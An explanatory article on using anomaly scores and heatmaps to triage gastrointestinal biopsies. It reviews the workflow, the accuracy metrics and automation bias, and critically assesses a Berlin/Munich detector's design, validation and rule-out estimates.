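# Anomaly scores and heatmaps as triage tools for pathologists

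## How a biopsy is diagnosed and where triage software enters

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue. A pathologist, a doctor who specialises in this work, examines the slices under a microscope or, increasingly, on a screen as a whole-slide image, which is a high-resolution scan of the glass slide. Software can analyse these scans too. Some programs, called anomaly detectors, learn what common findings look like and score how far a new slide departs from them. The program cuts the image into small squares, or patches, scores each one and combines the results into a slide anomaly score. It can also colour the slide by patch score to make a heatmap showing where the unusual tissue lies. Developers propose these outputs for triage, which means using a score to decide which cases a pathologist reads first or which cases get less scrutiny.

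### From tissue block to signed report

To take a stomach biopsy, a doctor pinches off a few small pieces of the stomach lining during an endoscopy and puts them in formalin, which preserves them. In *Tissue pathways for gastrointestinal and pancreatobiliary pathology*, the UK professional guidance on such specimens, Feakins, Allen and colleagues (2016) suggest at least six hours in formalin and no more than three days, though they found little published evidence for an ideal time. The laboratory embeds every piece in a block of wax and shaves off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Feakins and colleagues recommend taking sections at two or three depths, about 75 thousandths of a millimetre apart. Deeper sections sometimes reveal a lesion that was absent from the first ones. Staff then stain the sections with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, which turns cell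 nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink.

In a digital laboratory, the stained slide goes to a scanner, which captures thousands of small images and stitches them together. A typical scan takes up 1 to 2 gigabytes, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026). An image management system stores the file, and the pathologist opens it in a viewer. Triage software can run as soon as the scan exists, before anyone has looked at the slide.

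Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Pathology*, describe reading a biopsy as a kind of decision tree in which the pathologist identifies the type of lining, then decides whether disease is present and how severe it is. For gastritis (an inflamed stomach), the usual checklist covers the type and activity of the inflammation, loss of glands, replacement of stomach lining by intestinal-type lining, dysplasia (precancerous change) and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. After making the main diagnosis, the pathologist checks the remaining tissue for anything else. An unsuspected disease is likely to turn up during this check, which is also easy to shorten when a heatmap seems to show nothing else abnormal.

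If the inflammation looks typical of *Helicobacter* but no bacteria are visible, the pathologist orders a stain that picks them out. At the hospital in *Clinical, Endoscopic and Histologic Differences in Gastric Mucosa* (2025), every stomach biopsy gets a silver stain for the bacterium as well as H&E. Pathologists there keep immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to mark particular cells or organisms, mainly for cases where they still suspect infection after both stains. When a slide leaves doubt, the pathologist may also request deeper cuts into the block or a second opinion. Feakins and colleagues say at least two consultants should report any biopsy that shows or might show dysplasia, except for low-grade adenomas (a common type of polyp), though they acknowledge that evidence for a clinical benefit from double reporting is conflicting. The pathologist then signs a report with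 a description, a diagnosis and any comment, and the laboratory's information system passes it to the patient's record. The UK target is to report 80% of specimens within seven days of sampling and 90% within ten.

Most extra stains, deeper cuts and second opinions happen only if someone notices something on the H&E slide. A rare tumour mistaken for gastritis at that stage may never get the tests that would identify it.

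### Why laboratories want help

There are too few pathologists for the work. In evidence for the National Health Service's workforce plan, the Royal College of Pathologists (2025) put the vacancy rate for consultant histopathologists in the UK at 12% and estimated that about 40% of them would retire within ten years. Both figures rest on workforce data from 2018. More than 2,900 members answered the College's *Workforce census* in 2025, and 54% of pathologists said they did not have enough time for their daily workload. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, reported from the same census that only 5% of respondents said their service met all clinical demand within contracted hours. The census covers 17 specialties, some of which never handle a biopsy, so it is a loose guide to histopathology. The College also notes that there is no national dataset of pathology workload.

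The work per case has grown as well. In *Best practice recommendations*, Liebmann and Varma (2025) attribute this to rising clinical demand and the growing number of prognostic features that a report must cover. They add that going digital increases the work at first, because pathologists have to read cases on both glass and screen while they validate the new method. They propose taking fewer biopsies, arguing that those from a stomach that looks normal at endoscopy rarely change treatment. Hospitals that followed earlier versions of this advice reported 18–38% fewer gastrointestinal biopsies. This would remove some of the ordinary slides that a triage tool would otherwise send to the back of the queue.

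*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024), which presents a detector developed in Berlin and Munich, cites studies that found significant diagnostic errors in 0.1% to 10% of cases. The range is wide because the studies used different methods and selected different cases. It doesn't show how many of those errors an anomaly score would have prevented.

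### A classifier and an anomaly detector meet a melanoma

Most AI for pathology consists of supervised classifiers: models that developers train on labelled examples of the diseases the model is to recognise. Suppose a classifier for stomach biopsies has four labels, namely normal, *Helicobacter* gastritis, atrophic gastritis and reactive gastritis. Now it receives a biopsy from a patient whose skin melanoma has spread to the stomach. The classifier has no label for melanoma. In the commonest design its outputs are probabilities that add up to 100% across the available labels, so the tumour has to come out as normal or as some form of gastritis, possibly with a high probability attached. (Developers can add a label for "other", but then they need training examples of everything that "other" might contain, which is the problem they started with.)

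Those examples are hard to collect. *Gastric metastasis of malignant melanoma with osteosarcomatous differentiation* (2026) counts fewer than 120 melanoma metastases to the stomach in the medical literature. The true number is certainly larger, because *Case Report: Overlooked Skin Melanoma Unveiled by Gastric Metastasis* (2025) cites an autopsy series of 216 patients with advanced melanoma, 22.7% of whom had it in the stomach. These metastases often cause no symptoms, and those that are never biopsied provide no training slides. Melanoma is also only one of dozens of rare findings that a stomach biopsy can contain.

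Developers train an anomaly detector on common diagnoses, which it learns to treat as ordinary, so they don't need examples of each rare disease. Melanoma cells look unlike any of these common diagnoses, so patches containing them should score high and appear coloured on the heatmap. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues report that metastatic melanomas were among the tumours that scored high in their gastrointestinal biopsies.

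The anomaly score does not identify the disease, however. Doctors often confuse melanoma in the stomach with a primary stomach cancer, a lymphoma or a metastasis from the breast or lung, according to *Metastatic Melanoma Presenting as a Gastric Mass*, and the tumour can resemble nerve, muscle or bone. Pathologists need IHC to identify it. The anomaly detector can give them a reason to order IHC on a slide that they might otherwise have reported as gastritis.

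The meaning of an anomaly score depends on what the developers counted as ordinary. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) describes the standard approach of training on normal data only. The Berlin and Munich detector also treats common diseases as ordinary, including most types of stomach inflammation. A low score from such a detector therefore means that the tissue looks common, but not necessarily healthy. A patient with *Helicobacter* gastritis needs treatment, for example, but the score doesn't show this. Rarity is also a poor guide to danger, since some rare findings are harmless.

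### Four jobs for one score

A laboratory can use the score to order its queue, with pathologists reading the highest-scoring slides first. They still read every slide in full, so if a melanoma scores low, the harm is a delayed report. False alarms also cause delays, because each one pushes other patients' slides further back.

The software can use the patch scores to highlight regions. The pathologist then reads with the heatmap visible (a concurrent read) and looks at the coloured tissue first. If the heatmap leaves the melanoma uncoloured, the pathologist may still find it, or may miss it because they have got used to looking mainly at coloured areas. Colour on harmless tissue takes up the pathologist's time and may lead to an unnecessary stain.

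In a second read, the software checks a finished diagnosis. The pathologist reads the slide unaided, records "gastritis", and only then sees the score; a high score prompts another look. If the software misses the melanoma, the original diagnosis stands, and the patient is no worse off than in a laboratory without the software, provided the pathologist did not read faster because they expected the software to catch mistakes. A false flag leads to an unnecessary second look and may occasionally lead the pathologist to change a correct diagnosis.

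Under rule-out, a low score can remove a case from full human review. If a melanoma scores low, the laboratory reports the biopsy as ordinary without a pathologist properly examining the slide. Nothing later in the workflow catches the error, so the patient finds out only when the disease becomes apparent some other way.

Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues propose using the same anomaly score for flagging and prioritising cases, for highlighting tissue, for reducing missed diagnoses and eventually for automation. In *AI in medicine*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute involved in the work, the researcher Frederick Klauschen foresees about a quarter to a third of cases being handled automatically and the rest being prioritised. If the software gave a melanoma a low score, the case would wait a few days when the score only set the order of review, but the cancer would be missed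 when the score was used for automation. Good results in ordering the queue are therefore weak evidence that a tool can safely rule out disease. Because the consequences of an error depend on the use, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, want laboratories to validate a tool separately for each intended use.

The jobs can also overlap in practice. A pathologist who reaches the low-scoring cases in the queue at the end of a long day may skim them, and the laboratory is then using the software as a partial rule-out system without anyone having approved that use.

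Ruling out normal slides is even harder for a supervised classifier. Hosseini and colleagues describe cancer detectors that filter out obviously normal slides, but note that pathologists still have to review every slide because they also check for other conditions. An anomaly detector is a more natural candidate because it is designed to flag anything unusual.

### Measuring accuracy on 100 slides

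Suppose a laboratory runs an anomaly detector on 100 slides, 10 of them abnormal (containing some rare finding) and 90 ordinary. The laboratory picks a threshold and flags every slide that scores above it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal slides that the software flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of ordinary slides that it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged slides that are ordinary, here 72 of 73, or 98.6%. Of the 27 flags, 18 are false alarms, or two-thirds.

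NPV is easy to misread, though it seems to be the number that matters for rule-out. Software that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 90% on these slides, because 90 of the 100 are ordinary. NPV also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the 100 slides were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 5 missed slides among 45 unflagged ones, and an NPV of 89%. Researchers often enrich their test sets with rare cases to have enough of them, and Yousef and colleagues warn that predictive values from such sets may not apply to routine practice.

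All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal slide scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Ten abnormal and 90 ordinary slides make 900 such pairs, and if the abnormal slide scores higher in 855 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

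AUROC measures how well scores rank slides, so it suits queue ordering, but it can be badly misleading about rule-out. If the nine flagged abnormal slides score below an ordinary slide in a total of 9 comparisons, and the one missed slide scores below 36 of the ordinary slides, those 45 misranked pairs give an AUROC of 0.95. To catch the missed slide, the laboratory has to lower its threshold until only the 54 ordinary slides that score below that slide remain unflagged, so it can set aside at most 54 slides without missing an abnormal one. If the missed slide instead had the lowest score of all, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but the laboratory could not safely set aside any slides.

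### Trust, reliance and automation bias

These measures describe software running alone, but in three of the four jobs a pathologist still reads the slide in full. Trust is what a user believes about a tool, while reliance is how far the tool changes what the user does. A pathologist with a low opinion of a heatmap may still rely on it by skipping the uncoloured tissue when the queue is long. Automation bias is misplaced reliance. A pathologist may follow a wrong flag, for instance by calling inflamed but harmless glands dysplasia because the heatmap coloured them, or may miss something, such as a melanoma, because the software did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first and check any disagreement with the software, from uncalibrated reliance, in which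 the output anchors their judgement and they defer to it when they disagree. In the studies reviewed, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, but these studies, including one of mammography, were small or non-randomised, and none concerned anomaly detectors. A wrong anomaly flag may be easier to resist than a wrong diagnosis, since it gives the pathologist no disease name to agree with. There is less reason to expect this protection when the flag is missing, because an unflagged slide looks much the same whichever kind of software screened it.

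## The gastrointestinal anomaly detector from Berlin and Munich

Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues built their detector from stomach and colon biopsies at the Charité hospital in Berlin, then ran it, without retraining, on slides from the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. They posted a preprint in June 2024 and published the paper in *NEJM AI* that October. Two of the scoring methods they compared worked well. One measures how far a patch lies from ordinary tissue, and the other trains a network to tell the stomach or colon from other organs.

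### What counts as ordinary

Ten common findings account for about 90% of the biopsies, and 56 rarer diseases make up the rest. Six of the ten are stomach findings, which are normal tissue and five kinds of gastritis. The other four are colon findings, which are normal tissue and three types of polyp (low-grade adenomas, hyperplastic polyps and sessile serrated lesions).

The same kind of change can count as ordinary in one organ and anomalous in the other. Chronic gastritis counts as ordinary, but every form of colitis (inflammation of the colon) counts as an anomaly, including ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, which bowel clinics see regularly. A hyperplastic polyp is ordinary in the colon but anomalous in the stomach.

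| Slides | Stomach, Berlin | Colon, Berlin | Stomach, Munich | Colon, Munich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent findings | 961 | 1,012 | 164 | 63 |
| Malignant tumours | 60 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Other tumours and polyps | 22 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Inflammation | 12 | 52 | 2 | 55 |
| Other anomalies | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The Berlin set therefore has 1,973 slides of frequent findings and 200 anomalous ones. Each organ has exactly 100 anomalous slides, which suggests that the researchers collected cases up to a target rather than taking consecutive patients. This gave them a lot of variety, but 17 of the 33 anomalous stomach diagnoses have only one slide each. Melanoma, the example from the previous section, has four slides from the stomach and two from the colon. Results for any single rare disease are close to anecdotal, and only the broader groups have enough slides to support meaningful conclusions.

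Another 2,901 slides show other organs, such as prostate, kidney, liver and lung. Together with the Munich slides, they bring the total to 5,423 slides, which yield 17 million patches, or about 3,100 per slide.

Dippel and colleagues trained the detector on common findings but left out low-grade adenomas, although they counted them as ordinary in the tests. Normal colon shades into low-grade adenoma, then high-grade adenoma, then cancer, and patches from different stages can look nearly identical. Training on low-grade adenomas might therefore have led the detector to give some cancers low scores too. The low-grade adenomas got low scores anyway, because at patch level they resemble the deep crypts (tube-shaped glands) of a healthy colon.

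### Distance to the nearest ordinary patch

Supervised classifiers can be highly confident even on slides showing diseases they weren't trained to recognize, so low confidence is an unreliable way to catch unusual slides. Dippel and colleagues cite a study of a lung cancer classifier with a built-in uncertainty estimate. It assigned 21.5% of slides showing other cancers, with high confidence, to one of the two lung cancers it was trained to recognize. An anomaly detector needs a more direct measure of how ordinary a patch looks.

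The software first finds the tissue on the slide and cuts it into patches at a resolution of about 0.5 micrometres per pixel. It discards patches that are more than 80% background and adjusts the colours of the rest to match the average stain of the frequent findings.

In the first method, a pretrained neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for patches with similar tissue. These numbers serve as coordinates, so each patch is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The software stores the points for patches from frequent findings, and a new patch's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest stored points. A patch of ordinary gastritis is close to many stored gastritis patches and scores low, while a patch of melanoma should be far from all stored patches and score high.

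Whether this works depends on the quality of the features. With a network trained on everyday photographs, the slide AUROC in Berlin was 73.9% for stomach and 66.4% for colon. With CTransPath, which another group had trained on public pathology slides without diagnostic labels, it was 95.1% and 90.4%.

Many earlier detectors for pathology used reconstruction instead. An autoencoder, for example, is trained to compress and rebuild only ordinary images, so it should rebuild unusual ones badly. Dippel and colleagues' autoencoder reached only 63.7% for stomach and 65.6% for colon. The technique does better on factory products such as screws, where good examples vary far less than ordinary stomach tissue does.

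### Outlier exposure

The second method, outlier exposure, comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). A detector trained on a few kinds of anomaly tends to recognise only those, so Hendrycks and colleagues used a large, varied collection of images unrelated to the anomalies in the test. In one experiment, they showed random photographs as outliers to a network that recognises house numbers, and it could then also detect emojis and street-sign letters as anomalies. In a set of tests where the ordinary data were small photographs from ten classes, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%.

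For biopsies, Dippel and colleagues used other organs as the outliers. To build the stomach detector, they trained a network on equal numbers of patches from frequent stomach findings and from elsewhere in the body. The network gives each patch a score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the patch looks like it comes from somewhere else. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty:

- for a patch from a frequent stomach finding, the penalty is −ln(1 − *s*);
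- for a patch from another organ, it is −ln(*s*).

An ordinary stomach patch that scores 0.05 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while one that scores 0.95 adds about 3.0, so confident mistakes dominate early training. After training, the same *s* is the anomaly score for patches from new biopsies, all from the stomach.

This approach can find disease even though the network has learned to recognise kidneys and lungs, which a stomach biopsy doesn't contain. To separate stomach lining from small intestine, which looks fairly similar, the network must also learn the details of stomach glands and common gastritis. It treats any patch without those details as an outlier, so it can give a high score to melanoma cells, which don't form stomach glands.

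If this explanation is right, the choice of outliers should matter a great deal. Dippel and colleagues tested several choices on a single split into training and test slides, so the figures differ slightly from their main results.

| Outliers used in training | Slide AUROC, stomach | Slide AUROC, colon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday photographs | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Public slides of cancers from other organs | 88.8% | 82.7% |
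| Kidney from the Charité | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| Small intestine from the Charité | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Mixed organs from the Charité | 93.5% | 88.5% |
| All the Charité tissue types combined | 94.4% | 91.5% |

Photographs worked for Hendrycks and colleagues but hardly work here, because any network can tell a biopsy from a photograph of a dog by its pink and purple colours without learning anything useful about glands. The public cancer slides did better, but they showed mostly cancer, which limits the range of patterns. They also came from other laboratories, which process and stain tissue differently, and the network could use those differences as a shortcut. Slides from the same hospital make that shortcut much harder to use. For the colon detector, small intestine alone did as well as everything combined, which fits the idea that similar-looking outliers make the network learn more detail.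 The stomach detector gained more from variety. In the final version, half the outlier patches came from the digestive tract and half from other organs.

Some tissue, such as muscle and connective tissue, looks the same everywhere in the body. If it appeared among both the ordinary patches and the outliers, the network would be trained on conflicting labels, so Dippel and colleagues removed outlier patches whose features were too similar to those of ordinary patches. The filter may also help in cases of chronic gastritis, where intestinal-type lining often replaces the normal stomach lining. A network that has learned to treat small intestine as an outlier could give this common change a high score.

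On the Berlin slides, outlier exposure ranked whole slides about as well as the distance method with CTransPath, but it did better on patches. Patch AUROC measures how well a method distinguishes patches in anomalous regions from ordinary ones. In the single-split test, outlier exposure reached 90.9% for stomach and 90.4% for colon, against 87.2% and 84.3% for the distance method. A laboratory might not notice the difference if it only wanted to sort its queue, but it probably would if it wanted heatmaps.

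### From patch scores to a slide score

For the slide anomaly score, Dippel and colleagues take the mean of the highest-scoring 10% of patches.

Suppose a stomach slide has 1,000 patches. Twenty contain tumour and score 0.95, and the other 980 score 0.05. The slide's anomaly score is the mean of the top 10%, which here is the 20 tumour patches and 80 ordinary ones, so it is (20 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = 0.23. A second slide of the same size has no tumour, but 100 of its patches show slightly odd inflammation and score 0.30. Its anomaly score is therefore 0.30, which puts it ahead of the tumour slide in the queue.

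The heatmap reverses the order. It shows the 20 tumour patches in the strongest colour and the inflamed slide in a faint tint. A pathologist who opens the cancer slide with the heatmap on has a good chance of seeing the tumour at once. But in a sorted queue the pathologist opens that slide late, and under rule-out may never open it.

The score also depends on how much tissue is on the slide. The same 20 tumour patches would fill the top 10% of a slide with 200 patches and give a score of 0.95, but on a slide with 3,100 patches, the average in this study, they would give only 0.11. Laboratories often put several pieces of tissue on one slide, so a tumour confined to one piece can lose most of its effect on the score. Signet-ring cell cancer, which spreads through the stomach wall as scattered single cells, could easily take up that small a share of a biopsy.

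Other scoring rules have their own drawbacks. If the slide score were the highest patch score, the tumour slide would score 0.95 however small the tumour, but so would any slide with one badly folded patch. If it were the mean of all 1,000 patches, the tumour slide would score 0.07, barely above the 0.05 of a slide with nothing wrong. Using the top 10% of patches protects against stray errors and works best when a disease occupies at least a tenth of the tissue.

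### Building the heatmap

To make the heatmap, the software cuts the slide again into patches that overlap by 75 pixels, or about 0.04 millimetres. It makes ten altered copies of each patch, with different crops and small colour changes, and averages their scores. It then averages the scores of overlapping patches and colours each bit of tissue by the result. The map shows the anomaly scores directly, unlike an attention map, which shows how much weight a model gave to each patch.

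The averaging smooths the map, so a pathologist sees a coloured region instead of a chequerboard. It also blurs the edges and spreads some of the colour of a single high-scoring patch into its neighbours.

A patch AUROC of 91% means that an anomalous patch scores lower than about 9% of ordinary patches on average, or around 280 patches on a slide with 3,100. The number may vary between slides, with some producing far more false colour than others, and the 9% may be too high if the pathologists' outlines included some normal tissue around each lesion. Even so, a pathologist should expect some colour on harmless tissue.

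### Artefacts

Some of that colour will fall on artefacts, which are flaws, such as folds and tears, introduced when the laboratory handles the tissue. Artefacts look unusual but are not disease. If the anomalous slides had more of them than the normal slides, the detector could have scored well by picking up artefacts instead of disease. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious body language.

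The effect is common in anomaly detection. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every detector was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that finds faulty factory products by comparing raw pixels with those of the nearest good examples. It relied partly on fine detail in the background, a weakness that was not apparent from its results on the original test images. When the researchers resized the images with a better method, which smoothed out that detail, the share of faulty products it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

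Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues marked the artefacts on the anomalous slides and compared their detector's scores for artefacts and diseased regions. Diseased regions had a patch AUROC of 91.4% in the stomach and 90.5% in the colon, compared with 75.6% and 80.9% for artefacts. They conclude that artefacts did not have a major influence on the results.

This is fair for the anomalous slides, because the disease on them usually outscored the artefacts. But 80.9% means that a colon artefact scores higher than an ordinary patch about four times in five, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so artefacts will often show up on the heatmap. An ordinary slide has no disease to outscore a large fold, so the fold could move the slide up the queue. The test looked only at artefacts on anomalous slides, so it doesn't show how many false alarms of this kind a laboratory should expect.

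### How well the scores ranked slides

Dippel and colleagues divided the ordinary slides into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They used the anomalous slides only for testing. With outlier exposure, the slide-level AUROC was 95.0% for stomach and 91.0% for colon.

*AI Versus GI Disease* (Allerton, 2024) describes this as high accuracy, which is easily misread as the share of slides classified correctly. An AUROC of 95% means that if an anomalous stomach slide were placed in a queue with all 961 ordinary ones, ranked by anomaly score, about 48 of them would be ahead of it on average. In the colon, about 91 of 1,012 would be ahead. For a laboratory that wants unusual cases read sooner, this is a large improvement on random order. Positions vary widely around these averages, with many anomalous slides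 near the front and a few far back.

The detector mostly did well on cancers. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026), a summary for clinicians, describes the best model as highly accurate on unfamiliar cancers but prone to miss some subtle changes in tissue. This probably explains part of the gap between the stomach and colon results. Cancers account for 60 of the 100 anomalous stomach slides but only 31 of those from the colon, where 52 show inflammation. Inflamed colon often keeps much of its normal structure, so there is less for the detector to find. A hospital with a different mix of rare diseases would get a different AUROC from the same software.

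### The test in Munich

The Munich slides came from routine diagnostics between 2020 and 2023, and the laboratory used a different scanner. The five Berlin models averaged 94.5% for stomach and 85.9% for colon. The stomach result hardly changed, which is good evidence that the detector had learned features of tissue, not just of the Charité's slides. However, only 28 of the Munich stomach slides were anomalous, and 24 of those were cancers.

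The fall in AUROC for the colon, from 91.0% to 85.9%, could come from the new laboratory or from a different mix of cases. The detector did particularly poorly on two conditions: collagenous colitis, in which a band of collagen thickens under the surface of the colon, and pseudomelanosis, a harmless brown pigmentation. Dippel and colleagues also calculated the Munich colon results without them. They made up 15 of the 94 anomalous colon slides in Munich, but only 7 of 100 in Berlin. If the detector ranked these slides no better than chance and ranked all other anomalies equally well in both cities, the change in mix alone would lower the AUROC from 91.0% to about 87%, which is most of the drop. Among the ordinary colon slides, low-grade adenomas, which the detector had not trained on, made up 35 of 63 in Munich, compared with about a third in Berlin.

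The Munich slides were an easier test than routine work in two respects. The researchers excluded slides with pronounced tearing of a kind that did not occur in Berlin, and they matched the severity of colon inflammation to the Berlin cases. Both choices make the two hospitals easier to compare, but a working laboratory can't exclude its torn slides, which would probably cause false alarms given how artefacts scored in Berlin.

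Averaging over ten altered copies of each patch also helped the detector handle the new scanner. Without it, the Munich AUROC in the single-split test fell from 93.1% to 87.6% for stomach and from 84.6% to 82.2% for colon. In Berlin, the averaging made almost no difference, so a developer who tested only there could have dropped it to save computing time without noticing that this worsened performance on the new scanner.

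Differences between laboratories may be a bigger problem for the distance method, because it depends entirely on features from a pretrained network. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) warn that such networks pick up laboratory procedures and scanner hardware along with biology. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, simple models could use the features from any network in the study to identify which hospital most patches came from. An ordinary patch from a new hospital may therefore lie far from the stored ones just because it was stained differently.

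A hospital could also train its own version. Dippel and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around 100 slides of frequent findings per organ, and training took less than a day on a single graphics processor. To avoid the staining shortcut, the hospital would also want slides of other organs from its own laboratory, but most pathology archives have plenty of these.

### Conditions the detector misses

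Collagenous colitis matters more than its small share of the slides suggests. It causes chronic watery diarrhoea, and the colon usually looks normal at endoscopy, so doctors find it by biopsy. The abnormal band can be as thin as a hundredth of a millimetre, or about 20 pixels at the detector's resolution, and the glands around it look nearly normal, so most of a patch looks ordinary. If a laboratory used a low score to set such a case aside, the patient could go on having diarrhoea without an explanation, whereas missing pseudomelanosis does little harm.

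Other changes are too large to recognise in a single patch. After colitis, crypts may grow back branched or unevenly spaced, which a pathologist recognises by looking across a stretch of lining. If a detector scores one small patch at a time, each patch contains only a few crypts, and each crypt may look normal. Dippel and colleagues suggest combining several magnifications. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* also identifies patch scale and anomaly type as critical influences on performance.

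Patches of leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, are often indistinguishable from normal muscle, yet the leiomyomas in the Berlin set got fairly high slide scores. This is because muscle in general scored slightly higher than the lining, and biopsies usually contain little muscle, so a slide full of it scores higher than most. These slides seem to have been flagged correctly but for a partly wrong reason, and an unusually deep biopsy of healthy tissue might get a raised score too.

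Given these cases, Dippel and colleagues claim too much when they write that, by design, their approach can be expected to detect any pathological change among the rarer gastrointestinal findings. The design gives a reason to expect high scores for tissue that looks clearly different from ordinary stomach or colon within a single patch. Most cancers look that different, but a thin band of collagen, a row of misshapen crypts or a tumour that covers 2% of the slide may not.

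All of these results describe the software running alone. Pathologists outlined the diseased regions and looked at heatmaps, but none was tested using the tool to diagnose cases. The study therefore has no data on whether the score or the heatmap would help pathologists catch missed cancers, order useful stains or finish sooner. BIFOLD states that pathologists still need to confirm the diseases the detector finds. *Towards robust generalizable machine learning models for computational pathology*, Dippel's doctoral thesis (2025), presents the detector as one of several building blocks that bring pathology AI closer to clinical use.

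## How many biopsies an anomaly score could safely set aside

Under rule-out, a laboratory picks a threshold, and biopsies that score below it do not get full human review. Dippel and colleagues used their Berlin slides to estimate how many biopsies a laboratory could set aside. More than a third of stomach biopsies scored below every anomalous slide, but only about one in 24 colon biopsies did.

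### From percentages to biopsies

To catch all 100 anomalous stomach slides, the threshold must be just below the lowest score among them, which leaves 36.2% of stomach cases under it. If the laboratory accepts 99% sensitivity, missing one of the 100 anomalies, the share rises to 51.9%. At 95% sensitivity, it reaches 72.9%. For the colon, the shares at the same three sensitivities are 4.2%, 5.0% and 38.2%.

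These could be percentages of all slides or only of those with frequent findings. The preprint's results section refers only to "cases", but its discussion refers to up to a third of "biopsies with frequent findings", which suggests the second reading. Arithmetic doesn't confirm either reading, because most of the percentages don't match a whole number of slides out of either total, probably because they are averages over the five models.

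The table below applies the second reading to 1,000 biopsies from each organ, 100 of them anomalous and 900 with frequent findings. On the first reading, the top stomach figure would be about 360 instead of 326, so the choice makes little difference here.

| Sensitivity on the test slides | Ordinary stomach biopsies set aside | Ordinary colon biopsies set aside | Colon, without two conditions | Anomalies missed |
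| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 326 | 38 | 201 | 0 |
| 99% | 467 | 45 | 445 | 1 |
| 95% | 656 | 344 | 767 | 5 |

In the stomach, accepting one missed anomaly spares pathologists from reviewing another 141 biopsies. In the colon, it spares them only seven more, and one in every 46 colon biopsies set aside would then be anomalous. Using the same threshold policy for both organs would therefore make little sense.

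When abnormal slides are common, a tool that sets aside normal slides removes a much smaller share of all slides than of normal ones. *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas and colleagues, 2023) tested IGUANA, a supervised classifier that separates normal colon biopsies from abnormal ones. At 99% sensitivity, it could remove about 54% of normal slides from the queue, but 13% to 32% of all slides, depending on the laboratory.

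Setting aside a given share of biopsies probably saves a smaller share of working time, because ordinary biopsies tend to be quick to read. A laboratory can also save some of that time without setting any biopsies aside. In *Two-step artificial intelligence system for endoscopic gastric biopsy improves the diagnostic accuracy*, pathologists working with a supervised classifier saved about 156 minutes in total, about 100 of them by reading benign cases faster.

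### Six slides that change the colon result

The colon figures depend heavily on six slides. Three show pseudomelanosis and three show intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection in which bacteria form a thin fuzzy line on the surface of the colon lining. Without these slides, the share of biopsies a laboratory could set aside at 100% sensitivity rises from 4.2% to 22.3%. The share rises to 49.5% at 99% sensitivity and to 85.2% at 95% sensitivity.

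Dippel and colleagues exclude pseudomelanosis because it has no clinical significance, and spirochaetosis because even trained pathologists usually need special stains to find it. The first reason is sound, since missing a harmless pigment doesn't affect the patient. The second is weaker, because a pathologist who notices the fuzzy line can order the stain, which can't happen if nobody reads the biopsy.

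The preprint describes collagenous colitis as also needing special stains, yet the researchers kept it in the Berlin calculation. In Munich, where the detector did badly on it, they reported an extra result without it. The exclusions seem to depend on how well the detector performed, which makes the higher figures optimistic.

The excluded conditions would still turn up in practice. A threshold that misses one of all 100 anomalies sets aside 5.0% of ordinary slides, and one that misses five sets aside 38.2%. The threshold that sets aside 22.3% falls between these, so it must miss two to five of the six excluded slides. Its sensitivity on the full set is therefore 95% to 98% rather than 100%.

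In *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies*, Bilal, Tsang and colleagues (2023) tested CAIMAN, another supervised classifier. They similarly left out some slides with the same two conditions, which they considered slightly atypical but insignificant. Published set-aside rates for colon biopsies may therefore be better than those a laboratory would get on its own unfiltered slides.

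### What 100% sensitivity means with 100 anomalies

The 100% figure is guaranteed by how the threshold was chosen. A threshold set just below the lowest of the 100 known anomalous scores will catch all 100 anomalies, however good or bad the detector is. It would be more useful to know how often a new anomaly would fall below that threshold.

If a 101st anomaly arrives from the same source, each of the 101 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one has a 1 in 101 chance of falling below the threshold. A laboratory that sees 100 anomalies in 1,000 biopsies should expect to miss about one.

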